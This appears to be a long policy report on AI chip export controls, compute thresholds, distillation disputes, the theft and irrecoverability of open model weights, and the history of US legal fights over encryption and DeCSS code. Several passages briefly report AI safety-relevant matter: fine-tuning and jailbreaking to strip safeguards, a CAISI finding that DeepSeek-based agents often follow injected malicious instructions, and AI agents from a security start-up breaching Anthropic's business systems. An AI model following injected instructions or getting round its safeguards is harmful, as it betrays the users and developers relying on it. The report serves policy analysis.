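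In July, China called the three measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). President Trump may have little choice about signing them. An analyst told Marketplace that Trump wants the bill's military spending too much to veto it (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

### Renting chips abroad

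Instead of smuggling chips, a Chinese company can rent them in another country. It sends its data and instructions over the internet to a data centre in, say, Malaysia, and gets the results back. Ordinary export controls don't apply because the chips never enter China. Current American rules generally permit the arrangement as long as the customer is not under sanctions and the work is not for a banned use. Location checks wouldn't detect it, because the chips stay where they are supposed to be.

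ChinaTalk estimates that renting gives China more computing power than any other source:

| Source of China's AI computing power | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
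| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

The figure for renting is the least certain because cloud companies don't disclose how much they sell to Chinese customers. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much computing power China's AI models need, produced nearly the same total. By these numbers, ending all smuggling would remove about 16 percent of China's computing power, and ending all renting would remove about 36 percent.

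Distance seems unlikely to make overseas data centres unsuitable for large training runs, although ChinaTalk suggests it probably does. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the building. The developer in China only has to send the training text and later spend a few hours downloading the weights. China's own restrictions on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle than distance.

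The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would extend the Commerce Department's export powers to remote access, so the department could require a licence before a cloud company gave certain foreign customers access to controlled chips. In one respect this would be easier to enforce than a ban on smuggling, because the cloud company keeps the chip and can cut the customer off. But the cloud company has to know who the customer is, and a Chinese developer can rent through a company registered elsewhere. ChinaTalk therefore wants cloud providers to verify and report on their customers, as the Biden administration proposed in January 2024.

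Renting also gives Washington some influence that a ban would remove, because Chinese companies that depend on foreign data centres have to worry about losing access, while companies that own their chips do not. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Tang and Tran (2026) find that selling China the H200 helps its developers train frontier models in the short term but does not seem to slow its effort to replace American chips.

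### Whether compute still predicts danger

Even perfectly enforced chip controls would be of limited use if a dangerous model needed only a few chips, and developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen months. At that pace, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 in about 27 months. A fixed legal threshold would by then miss models as capable as those it was written to cover.

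DeepSeek's largest V4 model suggests that the compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen sharply. Its main training phase used roughly one-fiftieth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. DeepSeek released V4 in 2026 and puts it three to six months behind the leading models, which would make it at least as good as the best models of mid-2025, when xAI released Grok 4. The comparison is rough, because DeepSeek is assessing its own model, xAI may have used its chips inefficiently, and distillation may have supplied some of V4's ability. But even if these factors doubled the apparent saving, a twenty-five-fold reduction in about a year would be far faster than the historical average.

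Leading AI companies don't always use more compute for each new model. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and less capable model, because it put more effort into the later phases of training.

Better algorithms may save less computing power for people who have few chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examined an estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The important improvements it tested in small models accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the total came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over older designs grows with scale. Progress in training small models has therefore been much slower than the estimate implies, which strengthens the case for chip controls.

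Small models have still become capable, largely because companies with many chips train them and publish the weights. Epoch AI found in 2025 that a single gaming chip priced under $2,500 could run open models as good as the best models of six to twelve months earlier. A limit on chips would not stop the owner of a gaming chip from running those models. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that small, task-specific models, which don't need the most advanced chips, are becoming more valuable.

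Biology is the most worrying example. The American executive order of October 2023 set its general reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, but set it at only 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. A group with 100 of the example chips could finish a run of 10^23 operations in 29 days, and no export control could realistically keep every dangerous group below 100 chips.

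Computing done after training also affects what a model can do. Many models now reason at length before they answer, and they often solve harder problems when they have more time. A million tokens of reasoning would take the example model about eight minutes on one chip, counting only the arithmetic. A training threshold doesn't count this computing, so it applies equally to a model that answers at once and one that its user leaves running for a week.

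Chip limits can still restrict such use, but mainly at large scale. One attacker with eight chips can run the example model continuously. A government that wanted to run 100,000 copies at once, each producing 50 tokens a second, would need at least 2,500 chips, and considerably more in practice because chips also spend time fetching weights from memory. A chip shortage would therefore hinder a state that wanted to automate its research or run a vast hacking campaign, but would hardly affect a criminal with one target.

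### Perplexity as a trigger

If compute no longer tracks capability closely, lawmakers could base rules on a measure of the model itself. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a company show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web reported that they suggested using perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

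Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Evaluators give the model a passage it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the perplexity is:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose the model gave the correct tokens in a four-token passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity.

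A perplexity threshold has some advantages over counting operations. A more efficient training method lowers perplexity even if the compute stays the same, so the threshold would go out of date more slowly. Developers can measure perplexity during training, before they know what else the model can do. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also check its perplexity, whereas outsiders usually have to guess the training compute.

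Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, so the model can become much better at writing software or breaking into networks without predicting ordinary text any better. A company close to the limit would therefore have a reason to use its computing for reinforcement learning.

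A company could game the measure simply by training a model to predict text slightly worse while leaving its other skills alone. Regulators would also have to keep the test passages secret and correct for differences in how models divide text into tokens. They could deal with those problems, but they could not close the gap between predicting text and carrying out tasks. Perplexity might work as a warning sign alongside compute and spending, with regulators using direct tests of dangerous abilities to decide what a company may do.

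### What China's progress shows

Chatham House concludes that chips are no longer a reliable chokepoint. It blames more efficient algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a grey market that is growing faster than the agencies trying to contain it. China's results partly support this view. After four years of controls, DeepSeek claims to be only months behind and Moonshot AI has published a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, so the controls have failed if their purpose was to stop China from building advanced models.

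Others think the controls have worked by keeping computing power scarce in China. Chris McGuire, a former American official, argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, can't catch up with Nvidia and that the controls should stay. Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute* reports that Huawei made about 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while China legally received roughly a million Nvidia chips, most of them weakened versions. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about an eighth of the world's AI computing power, even counting smuggled and rented chips.

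The smuggling is evidence that computing is scarce. Restricted chips can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI, and buyers would not pay that much if they could easily get enough computing elsewhere. People do get round the controls, as Chatham House says, but doing so costs money and takes time.

The two sides are partly measuring different things. The lag between the best Chinese and American models depends on what one developer can do with its largest training run, and a few tens of thousands of chips are enough to train a strong model. A country's total chip supply determines how many experiments its researchers can try and how many people or automated agents can use the resulting models. A country whose best model is only months behind can therefore still be years behind in its capacity to run it.

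Beijing has blocked the H20 and has discouraged and rationed purchases of the H200. Chinese officials may no longer consider American chips essential, or they may accept slower progress now in order to build up domestic chipmakers. In either case, Chinese policy causes some of the scarcity in China, which makes the effect of the American controls harder to judge.

The measures in the defence bill could provide a better test. If a shortage of chips is holding Chinese developers back, a ban on Blackwell sales combined with limits on renting should widen their lag over the following 18 months. If they can make up for missing chips with better methods, the lag should stay about the same. But analysts would also need to know how many chips Beijing had turned away to learn much from the result.

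## Whether weights can be kept secret or withdrawn once published

A model's abilities can spread beyond its developer in three ways. Someone can steal the weights, a competitor can train its own model on the original model's answers (distillation), or the developer can publish the weights. Developers can make theft and distillation harder, but they can't reverse publication.

### Theft

The best-known leaks involve weights that a developer had already shared with outsiders. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language models only to approved researchers. About a week later someone posted a link that let anyone copy the files from other users' computers, James Vincent reported in The Verge that March. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but there was no central copy to remove. In January 2024 the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of an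 early customer had leaked one of Mistral's models. The leaks help explain why RAND's security levels require few copies and few people with access.

Two incidents in October 2026 came closer to the leading companies' secrets, though neither is known to have exposed weights. On 9 October the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer whom they accuse of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and TechSpot reported that OpenAI had seen no sign of access to model weights. A microphone could record a discussion of training methods, though not the weights themselves. RAND considers such know-how far harder to contain than weights.

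In the other incident, AI agents run by Cathedral, a security start-up, got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. According to eSecurity Planet, they reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic said the intrusion had exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations. It also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of Anthropic's programme for outside security testers. Cathedral said it had followed research standards. Anthropic's statement that no weights were exposed is mild evidence that it keeps them separate from its business systems.

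No theft of model weights by a state has been publicly confirmed, but one could have happened without becoming public. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice, and an intelligence service has no reason to announce its success.

### How distillation works

A company that distils a rival's stronger model gets the most from answers that include reasoning, because its own model can then learn the method as well as the result. The company can also train its model by reinforcement learning, using the rival model's grades of that model's work as rewards.

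Distillation copies a model's behaviour on the kinds of task covered by the questions put to it. It doesn't transfer the weights or the architecture, and it transfers little skill in other areas. The copying company still needs a capable model of its own and the chips to train it. The original's safeguards are also unlikely to carry over, since the company wants useful answers and has little reason to collect refusals.

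Anthropic tested how much hiding a model's full reasoning hinders distillation. Xu Chao's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's defences, gives the results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. A model that Anthropic trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4 percent of them, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning solved 71.8 percent. So hiding the full reasoning helps, but a distiller can still learn a good deal from summaries. How much is unclear without the model's score before any training on Claude's outputs.

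### The accusations and the replies

OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. According to Asia Times, OpenAI wrote in a February 2026 memorandum to a House committee that DeepSeek had used distillation to free-ride on American work.

Anthropic published figures later that month. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

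| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, and politically safe replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of software tools, programming, and operating a computer |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and use of software tools |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers that spread requests over many accounts. One reseller managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. The three campaigns averaged only about 700 exchanges per account, which would not look odd for a busy programmer. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns by their repetitive prompts and coordinated timing, and traced some accounts to particular researchers. When Anthropic released a new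 model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

These numbers are large for a customer but small for a training run. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the three campaigns together would have produced about 33 billion tokens, less than 0.2 percent of the example model's training text. DeepSeek's share would be 300 million tokens, while its largest V4 model was trained on 33 trillion. Distillation on this scale could improve the later phases of training, where a small amount of excellent material has a large effect, but it could not replace the first phase. However, Anthropic could count only what it detected, and the practice seems to have grown. Xu reports that by October the company was turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers.

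Anthropic also argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls. It says that much of the Chinese progress that seems to show the controls have failed comes from American models, and that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips. This argument is only partly convincing, because a developer does need chips to train on the answers it collects, but Anthropic's own chips produce those answers.

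The most serious accusation came from the White House in July 2026, just after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model with a "sophisticated internal platform" that switched between access methods to avoid detection. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that he also accused the company of acquiring servers with Nvidia's banned GB300 chips and using GB300s in Thailand, probably for training. Kratsios has not published the evidence.

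Moonshot denied that distillation explained K3's performance and credited original improvements to the model's architecture, according to DW (2026). The Chinese government first responded directly in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, which rejected the accusation and added that distillation is common in both countries. Those two claims fit together awkwardly, but distillation is common in both countries. Anthropic itself calls it a legitimate method that companies routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models, and Fortune asked where theft ends and standard practice begins.

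When the American company Thinking Machines Lab launched its Inkling model in July 2026, it said it had largely copied the architecture of a DeepSeek model and had started the later phase of training with text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Asia Times reports that critics consider this distillation too. One difference is that Thinking Machines disclosed what it did, whereas Anthropic describes distillation through fake accounts and deception. The dispute is therefore largely about how a developer got access, which a provider's terms of service can govern, and less about whether one model may learn from another.

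### Whether companies can stop distillation

A provider can stop distillation in progress because every answer comes from the provider's own servers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99 percent. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, describes three of these methods. Anthropic stopped some users from editing conversation records, which can be a way to extract hidden reasoning. It also added a system that detects attempts to extract the model's abilities in bulk, and it made repeated attempts more expensive by cutting usage limits and charging for some blocked requests.

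The detection system wrongly flags fewer than one legitimate request in 1,000, but a service that handles a billion requests could still block up to a million legitimate ones. Anthropic also gives up revenue, and a distiller can move to a less careful provider, so Anthropic wants its competitors to adopt similar defences.

There is some evidence that defences against distillation work. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer Z.AI missed its November release date for GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters. An unnamed person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. Z.AI did release a smaller model that month, which it says performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. The defences may slow Chinese developers without stopping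 them. They can't remove what earlier models have learned from Claude, and if a developer publishes the weights of such a model, anyone who downloads them gets those abilities.

### Why recall fails

To recall a published model, someone would have to find every copy and get every holder to delete it, but the developer doesn't know who the holders are. Websites may record downloads, but anyone who has downloaded the file can pass it on privately, rename it, compress it or merge it with another model. A file of weights doesn't contact its developer or expire. If the developer releases a safer version, someone who misuses the model can keep using the old one.

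The safeguards in the file don't last either. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes the same parameters that hold everything else it has learned. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further and undo the refusals while keeping most of its abilities. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, says that removing the safeguards takes minimal effort. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), who work there, note in *Beyond the Binary* that users can also get round safeguards by jailbreaking, or wording a request so that the model fails to refuse it.

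Some researchers have tried leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered material relevant to biological weapons from the training text of small models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the subject, but they could still use such information when a user supplied it in the prompt. Nobody has shown that filtering works as well for hacking, which relies on the same skills as ordinary programming.

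Published models also differ in how well their safeguards work before anyone tampers with them. In 2025, CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing body, compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. Both results matter to a business choosing a model, but they matter less for a skilled attacker, who can retrain any open-weight model to remove its safeguards, however careful its developer was.

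### Kimi K3 and the restrictions Washington considered

The hardest case for any government is a powerful model that a foreign company publishes. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, writes that by independent measures, K3 is within one generation of the leading American models. Between the announcement and the release, only Moonshot or the Chinese government could have kept the weights private.

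Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, reported on 20 July that the administration was again considering a ban on Chinese AI models because of cybersecurity concerns, and that downloadable weights could make a ban nearly impossible to enforce. Sharma lists as options an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and designation on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly threatened sanctions and Entity List designations for companies that conduct covert, industrial-scale distillation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

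Bessent's threat concerned how a company had made its model, not how dangerous the model was. It would not apply to a Chinese developer that trained an equally capable model without copying anyone, even though that model's published weights would be just as useful to an attacker.

The administration had already been somewhat reluctant to use the Entity List. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. After K3 appeared, the Bureau of Industry and Security opened a formal investigation into Chinese developers' access to American chips. *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* (Schwartz) reported that an official described the talks about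 listing Moonshot as preliminary. Zhou found that by mid-October the government had not listed any Chinese developer of open-weight models over distillation. David Sacks had suggested that companies' own defences made government action less urgent.

### The points of control that remain

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a developer has lost control of its weights, but only if the government applies them at the right chokepoints. Several organisations stand between a published file and its users, and each gives a government a different kind of leverage.

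The most obvious way to withdraw published weights is to have hosting sites remove them. Hugging Face is an American company, so the United States could order it to take down a model, which would make copies harder for casual users to find. But the order would not bind a Chinese site, and the LLaMA leak shows that users can distribute weights without a hosting site. Sharma doubts that an outright ban on downloading would be lawful. A takedown would be most useful in the first hours after publication, before many people had copied the file, but officials would rarely have finished testing the model by then.

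Cloud providers are easier to regulate because there are fewer large ones and they run an ongoing service. A provider that sells access to K3 knows it is doing so, and could refuse suspicious requests or withdraw the model. If a customer rents chips and loads a private copy, the provider may know who is paying but not which model is running. A rule that made providers liable for hosting Chinese models would therefore affect ordinary businesses that buy a ready-made service more than customers who set up the model themselves.

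Kimi K3's licence gives Washington some extra leverage over large hosting providers, because it requires them to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. If financial sanctions barred Americans from dealing with Moonshot, those providers could not make the agreement and so could not lawfully offer the model. Smaller hosts and people who run the model on private machines need no agreement.

Among business users, the government has the most power over those it pays. Sharma notes that every restriction Congress has enacted on Chinese models works through government purchasing. The defence act of December 2025, for example, ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. The China FIREWALL Act, a bill from October 2026, would bar federal agencies from buying Chinese models and any software that relies on them. A company that wanted to sell to the government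 might then have to stop using those models in its products.

The Senate's version of the next defence bill would go further by covering derivative models, which it defines as those substantially derived from a restricted model through fine-tuning, distillation, merging or compression. This is meant to stop companies from renaming Chinese models. But the definition could arguably cover Inkling, an American model, because Moonshot and DeepSeek are on the bill's list. An agency would also have trouble proving where a model came from, since distillation leaves no copied file to compare.

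Purchasing rules can protect the government from hidden faults, censorship and dependence on a foreign supplier. They don't stop criminals from downloading the same weights, because they apply only to federal contracts. An article in Tech Policy Press opposes banning open models but argues for requiring their developers to reduce foreseeable risks. This requirement could improve American models before publication, but Moonshot would have to comply only if it wanted access to American customers.

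Sanctions and the Entity List target the publisher. A designation could cut Moonshot off from American chips, software and cloud services, but the Entity List controls what goes to a company, so it would not by itself prohibit an American from using weights that are already public. Just Security recommends starting with existing powers and escalating if the distillation continues. These measures punish past conduct and may delay the next model, but they can't affect the copies of K3 that people already have.

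The same is true of the limits on renting chips abroad, which Washington tightened with a new rule in mid-November 2026. The rule requires overseas data centres serving companies from China, Russia, Iran and some other countries to identify their end users (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). It also adds licensing requirements for chip sales to five countries with a high risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Thailand.

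People familiar with Moonshot's plans told Reuters, in a report carried by The Business Times, that losing all its overseas computing could stretch the gap between the company's major releases from six months to a year or more. No rule about the weights themselves has caused such a delay in the release of open-weight models.

### What it takes to run a private copy

Chips are the last point of control, and the first requirement is enough memory to hold the weights. A user can halve the example model's terabyte by storing each parameter in half a byte, usually with a small loss of quality. Nvidia's B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory. Its rental price in late November 2026 was $7.19 an hour, according to an index that The Business Times cites, which gives these minimum costs:

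| Model | Size of weights | B300 chips needed | Memory left for the work | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example model, one byte per parameter | 1,000 GB | 4 | 152 GB | $690 |
| Example model, half a byte per parameter | 500 GB | 2 | 76 GB | $345 |
| Kimi K3 as published | 1,560 GB | 6 | 168 GB | $1,035 |

Memory also limits the speed. For each token of a single conversation the chips must read the 100 billion active parameters, or 100 gigabytes at one byte each. A B300 reads about 8,000 gigabytes a second, so four of them have a ceiling of 320 tokens a second:

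4 × 8,000 ÷ 100 = 320

Suppose they manage 100 tokens per second in practice. The user then gets about 8.6 million tokens a day at $80 per million. That is at least 16 times the running cost that RAND cites for a commercial service, because a company can serve several customers with each reading of the weights. Running the model privately is therefore expensive per token, but a month of continuous use would still cost only about $21,000, compared with nearly $17 million for the final training run.

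A user who bought the chips would not have to deal with a cloud company. Four chips and their server should draw less than 10 kilowatts, so electricity use, which helps reveal a training cluster, would not reveal them. The November rule would hardly affect a small user either, since it targets large amounts of computing power and customers from particular countries.

A patient user doesn't need AI chips. An ordinary server with somewhat more than a terabyte of memory and a memory bandwidth of 500 gigabytes a second could produce up to five tokens a second, or about 430,000 a day. That is fast enough to answer one person's questions, but too slow for an attack that requires hundreds of agents working together. No chip control now under discussion would apply to that server.

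### Whether publishers will stop by themselves

The only sure way to keep a foreign model's weights out of circulation is for the developer not to publish them. There are some signs that Chinese companies are becoming more cautious about publishing. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* cites Tencent, which keeps its flagship language models closed. Alibaba also kept its best models private from late 2025 and published only smaller ones. But the Atlantic Council notes that Alibaba again published a flagship model in July 2026, days after President Xi Jinping praised open-source AI in a speech in Shanghai.

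Companies have commercial reasons both to publish their weights and to withhold them. Publishing weights lets other firms sell the same model, yet Moonshot's revenue from its paid service has reportedly tripled since K3 came out. Free weights attract developers, many of whom would rather pay Moonshot than run such a large model themselves. As models grow and training gets more expensive, a company may still decide it can't afford to give its best one away.

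The Chinese government could decide whether its companies publish their weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi's speech also called for security and control, and thinks Beijing has not yet settled how to balance them with openness. According to Sharma, Beijing is reportedly considering export controls on the weights of its companies' most advanced models. Such controls could prevent a release. Countries that had built on Chinese models could keep using the versions they had downloaded, but would need another supplier for the next one.

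## How courts and regulators treated encryption, DVD and gun code

Governments wanted to keep certain files off the internet long before anyone published model weights. American law restricted encryption programs in the 1990s and, from 2000, a program that unlocks DVDs. It has restricted files for 3D-printed guns since 2013. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, cited the encryption fight in 2026 when it opposed export controls on AI models, arguing that courts had recognised code as speech. Others conclude from these cases that nobody can regulate code at all.

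That lesson mixes a claim about the law with a claim about what works. A court can strike down an effective restriction or uphold one that most people ignore. So for each case, we need to know both what the judges decided and what happened to the code.

### PGP and the exportable book

In the early 1990s the United States classed encryption software as a munition, like tanks and fighter jets. Exporting it required a State Department licence, partly because strong encryption would make it harder for American intelligence agencies to read foreign messages. Posting it on the internet also counted as an export and could bring a severe prison sentence, according to *Cold War encryption laws stand, but not as firmly* (McCullagh, 2003).

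In June 1991, Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program for encrypting email. Other people posted it online, and it soon spread abroad. Federal investigators spent about three years examining whether Zimmermann had broken export law, then closed the case in January 1996 without bringing charges, so no court decided whether posting PGP was legal. The investigation didn't stop development of the program, and volunteers outside the United States helped write later versions, which used a Swiss encryption method.

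The export rules didn't cover printed books. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code, the human-readable text of the program, as a book that readers could scan. Two years later Zimmermann's company printed the source code of a new version, which filled thousands of pages. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and posted a working program.

In 1994 the State Department told Phil Karn, an engineer, that a textbook containing encryption source code needed no export licence but that a disk with the same code did. Karn sued, and in 1996 a federal judge in Washington upheld the decision. The judge assumed that source code was speech but found that the government restricted the disk because of what it could do in a computer, not because of the ideas on it. The appeals court sent the case back in 1997 without deciding the speech question, because responsibility for most encryption had just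 moved to the Commerce Department. New rules in 2000 made the dispute moot.

The distinction between paper and disk had some logic, since a disk saves a foreign user the work of typing or scanning. But the European volunteers showed that requiring this work did little to keep code from foreign users.

### How the Bernstein case ended

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, developed an encryption method called Snuffle and described it in an academic paper and in source code. The State Department refused him permission to publish either one, as Rozenshtein (2024) recounts in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. Bernstein sued in February 1995.

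Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code counted as speech under the First Amendment. That December, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (Patel, 1996), she held that the licensing requirement was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a rule that forbids or licenses speech before publication. American courts presume such rules to be unconstitutional. She objected to the procedure, which gave applicants too little protection against officials who delayed or refused a licence.

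Just before this ruling, the government had moved regulation of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department. In August 1997, Patel also struck down the new rules and ordered the government not to enforce them against anyone who wanted to use, discuss or publish Bernstein's program. About two weeks later, she suspended the order while the government appealed.

A three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, sided with Bernstein in May 1999. The majority said cryptographers use source code to state ideas precisely and check one another's work, much as mathematicians use equations. It expressed no opinion on object code, the version that a computer runs. The dissenting judge regarded encryption source code as a tool for building something. In September the court's active judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel. The chief judge's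 order, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (Hug, 1999), withdrew the panel's opinion, which has had no legal force since.

The larger panel never heard the case. The government loosened its rules in January 2000, and the Ninth Circuit sent the dispute back to Patel. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome. At a hearing in October 2002, a government lawyer promised not to enforce several parts of the rules. For example, researchers at a conference would not have to email the government whenever they changed an algorithm.

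Patel relied on those promises, saw no live threat of enforcement, and dismissed the case in 2003 without deciding whether the new rules were constitutional. *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003) quotes her as saying that Bernstein could return if he faced "a concrete threat of enforcement". Summaries of the case date the ruling to July, although Bernstein announced it on 15 October. They give the ground as lack of standing, while Bernstein's website, cr.yp.to, calls it ripeness.

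Later accounts often misreport how Bernstein's case ended. Rozenshtein writes that the State Department settled with Bernstein, and Mark and Scher (2025) write in *Governing AI R&D* that the government withdrew the case. The Clearinghouse legal database entry for *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* instead records a judgment for the government and no relief for Bernstein. He got looser rules and a set of promises, but no binding precedent.

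### Junger and the new export rules

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code but would need a licence to export it electronically. A trial judge ruled for the government in 1998. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, reversed and held that the First Amendment protects source code. The court compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate.

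*Junger v. Daley* is still in force and is the strongest appeals-court ruling for people who want to publish code. The court said that judges should consider what code does when they apply intermediate scrutiny, a test that allows a restriction if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and restricts speech no more than necessary. It sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules passed that test.

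By then the government had conceded most of what Junger wanted. Since January 2000, people had been able to publish encryption source code without a licence if they notified the government. A notice in June 2002 extended the exemption to the matching object code, according to a reader's correction to Brockmeier (2003). Companies could also sell most retail encryption products abroad, whatever their strength, after a single government review.

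The exemption left some duties in place. According to Bernstein, as relayed by the mailing list Politech, cryptographers still had to send their software to the National Security Agency before showing it to foreigners, and had to wait for approval if the source code wasn't public. His lawyers complained that the notice requirement applied to code published electronically but not on paper, so part of the distinction Karn had challenged remained.

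McCullagh reports that people credited Bernstein's case and two similar ones with forcing the government to loosen its encryption rules. The lawsuits probably helped, but the only injunction in Bernstein's case had been suspended for more than two years when the rules changed. The government also had commercial reasons to loosen the rules, even if it expected to win in court. Software companies had complained for years about losing foreign customers, and online shopping needed strong encryption.

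Until 2000 the controls did affect ordinary products. Netscape sold Americans a web browser with 128-bit encryption keys but gave most foreign users a version with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for computers to try them all. In 1995 a French researcher found a key this way in eight days, using about 120 workstations. Anyone abroad could get PGP, but most people used the encryption that came with their software, and software companies obeyed the law.

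That success left a lasting security weakness. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys designed for export, and that attackers could trick some browsers into using them. The rules also affected software that couldn't encrypt anything. In a filing listed in EFF's *Bernstein v. US Dept. of State*, an archive of court documents, the programmer Brian Behlendorf described how the National Security Agency had classified the Apache web server as controlled encryption software.

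### The DVD decryption program

Film companies scrambled the contents of DVDs and let manufacturers build players only under a licence that restricted copying. In 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Lech Johansen, and two others released DeCSS, a program that undid the scrambling. Eric Corley, who published the hacker magazine *2600*, posted the program's source and object code on the magazine's website.

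Eight film studios sued Corley under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law that bans distributing tools for breaking copy protection. A judge in New York ordered him to remove the program and stop linking to copies elsewhere. In November 2001 the Second Circuit upheld the order in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*.

The court accepted that both forms of the code were speech, because a programmer could read them and learn from them. But the law applied to DeCSS because the program could instruct a computer to unlock a disc, and the court held that this ability was not speech. It applied intermediate scrutiny, as the Sixth Circuit had proposed in *Junger*, and upheld the restriction. The two decisions are more compatible than people often suggest, because a court can treat code as speech and still let the government restrict it.

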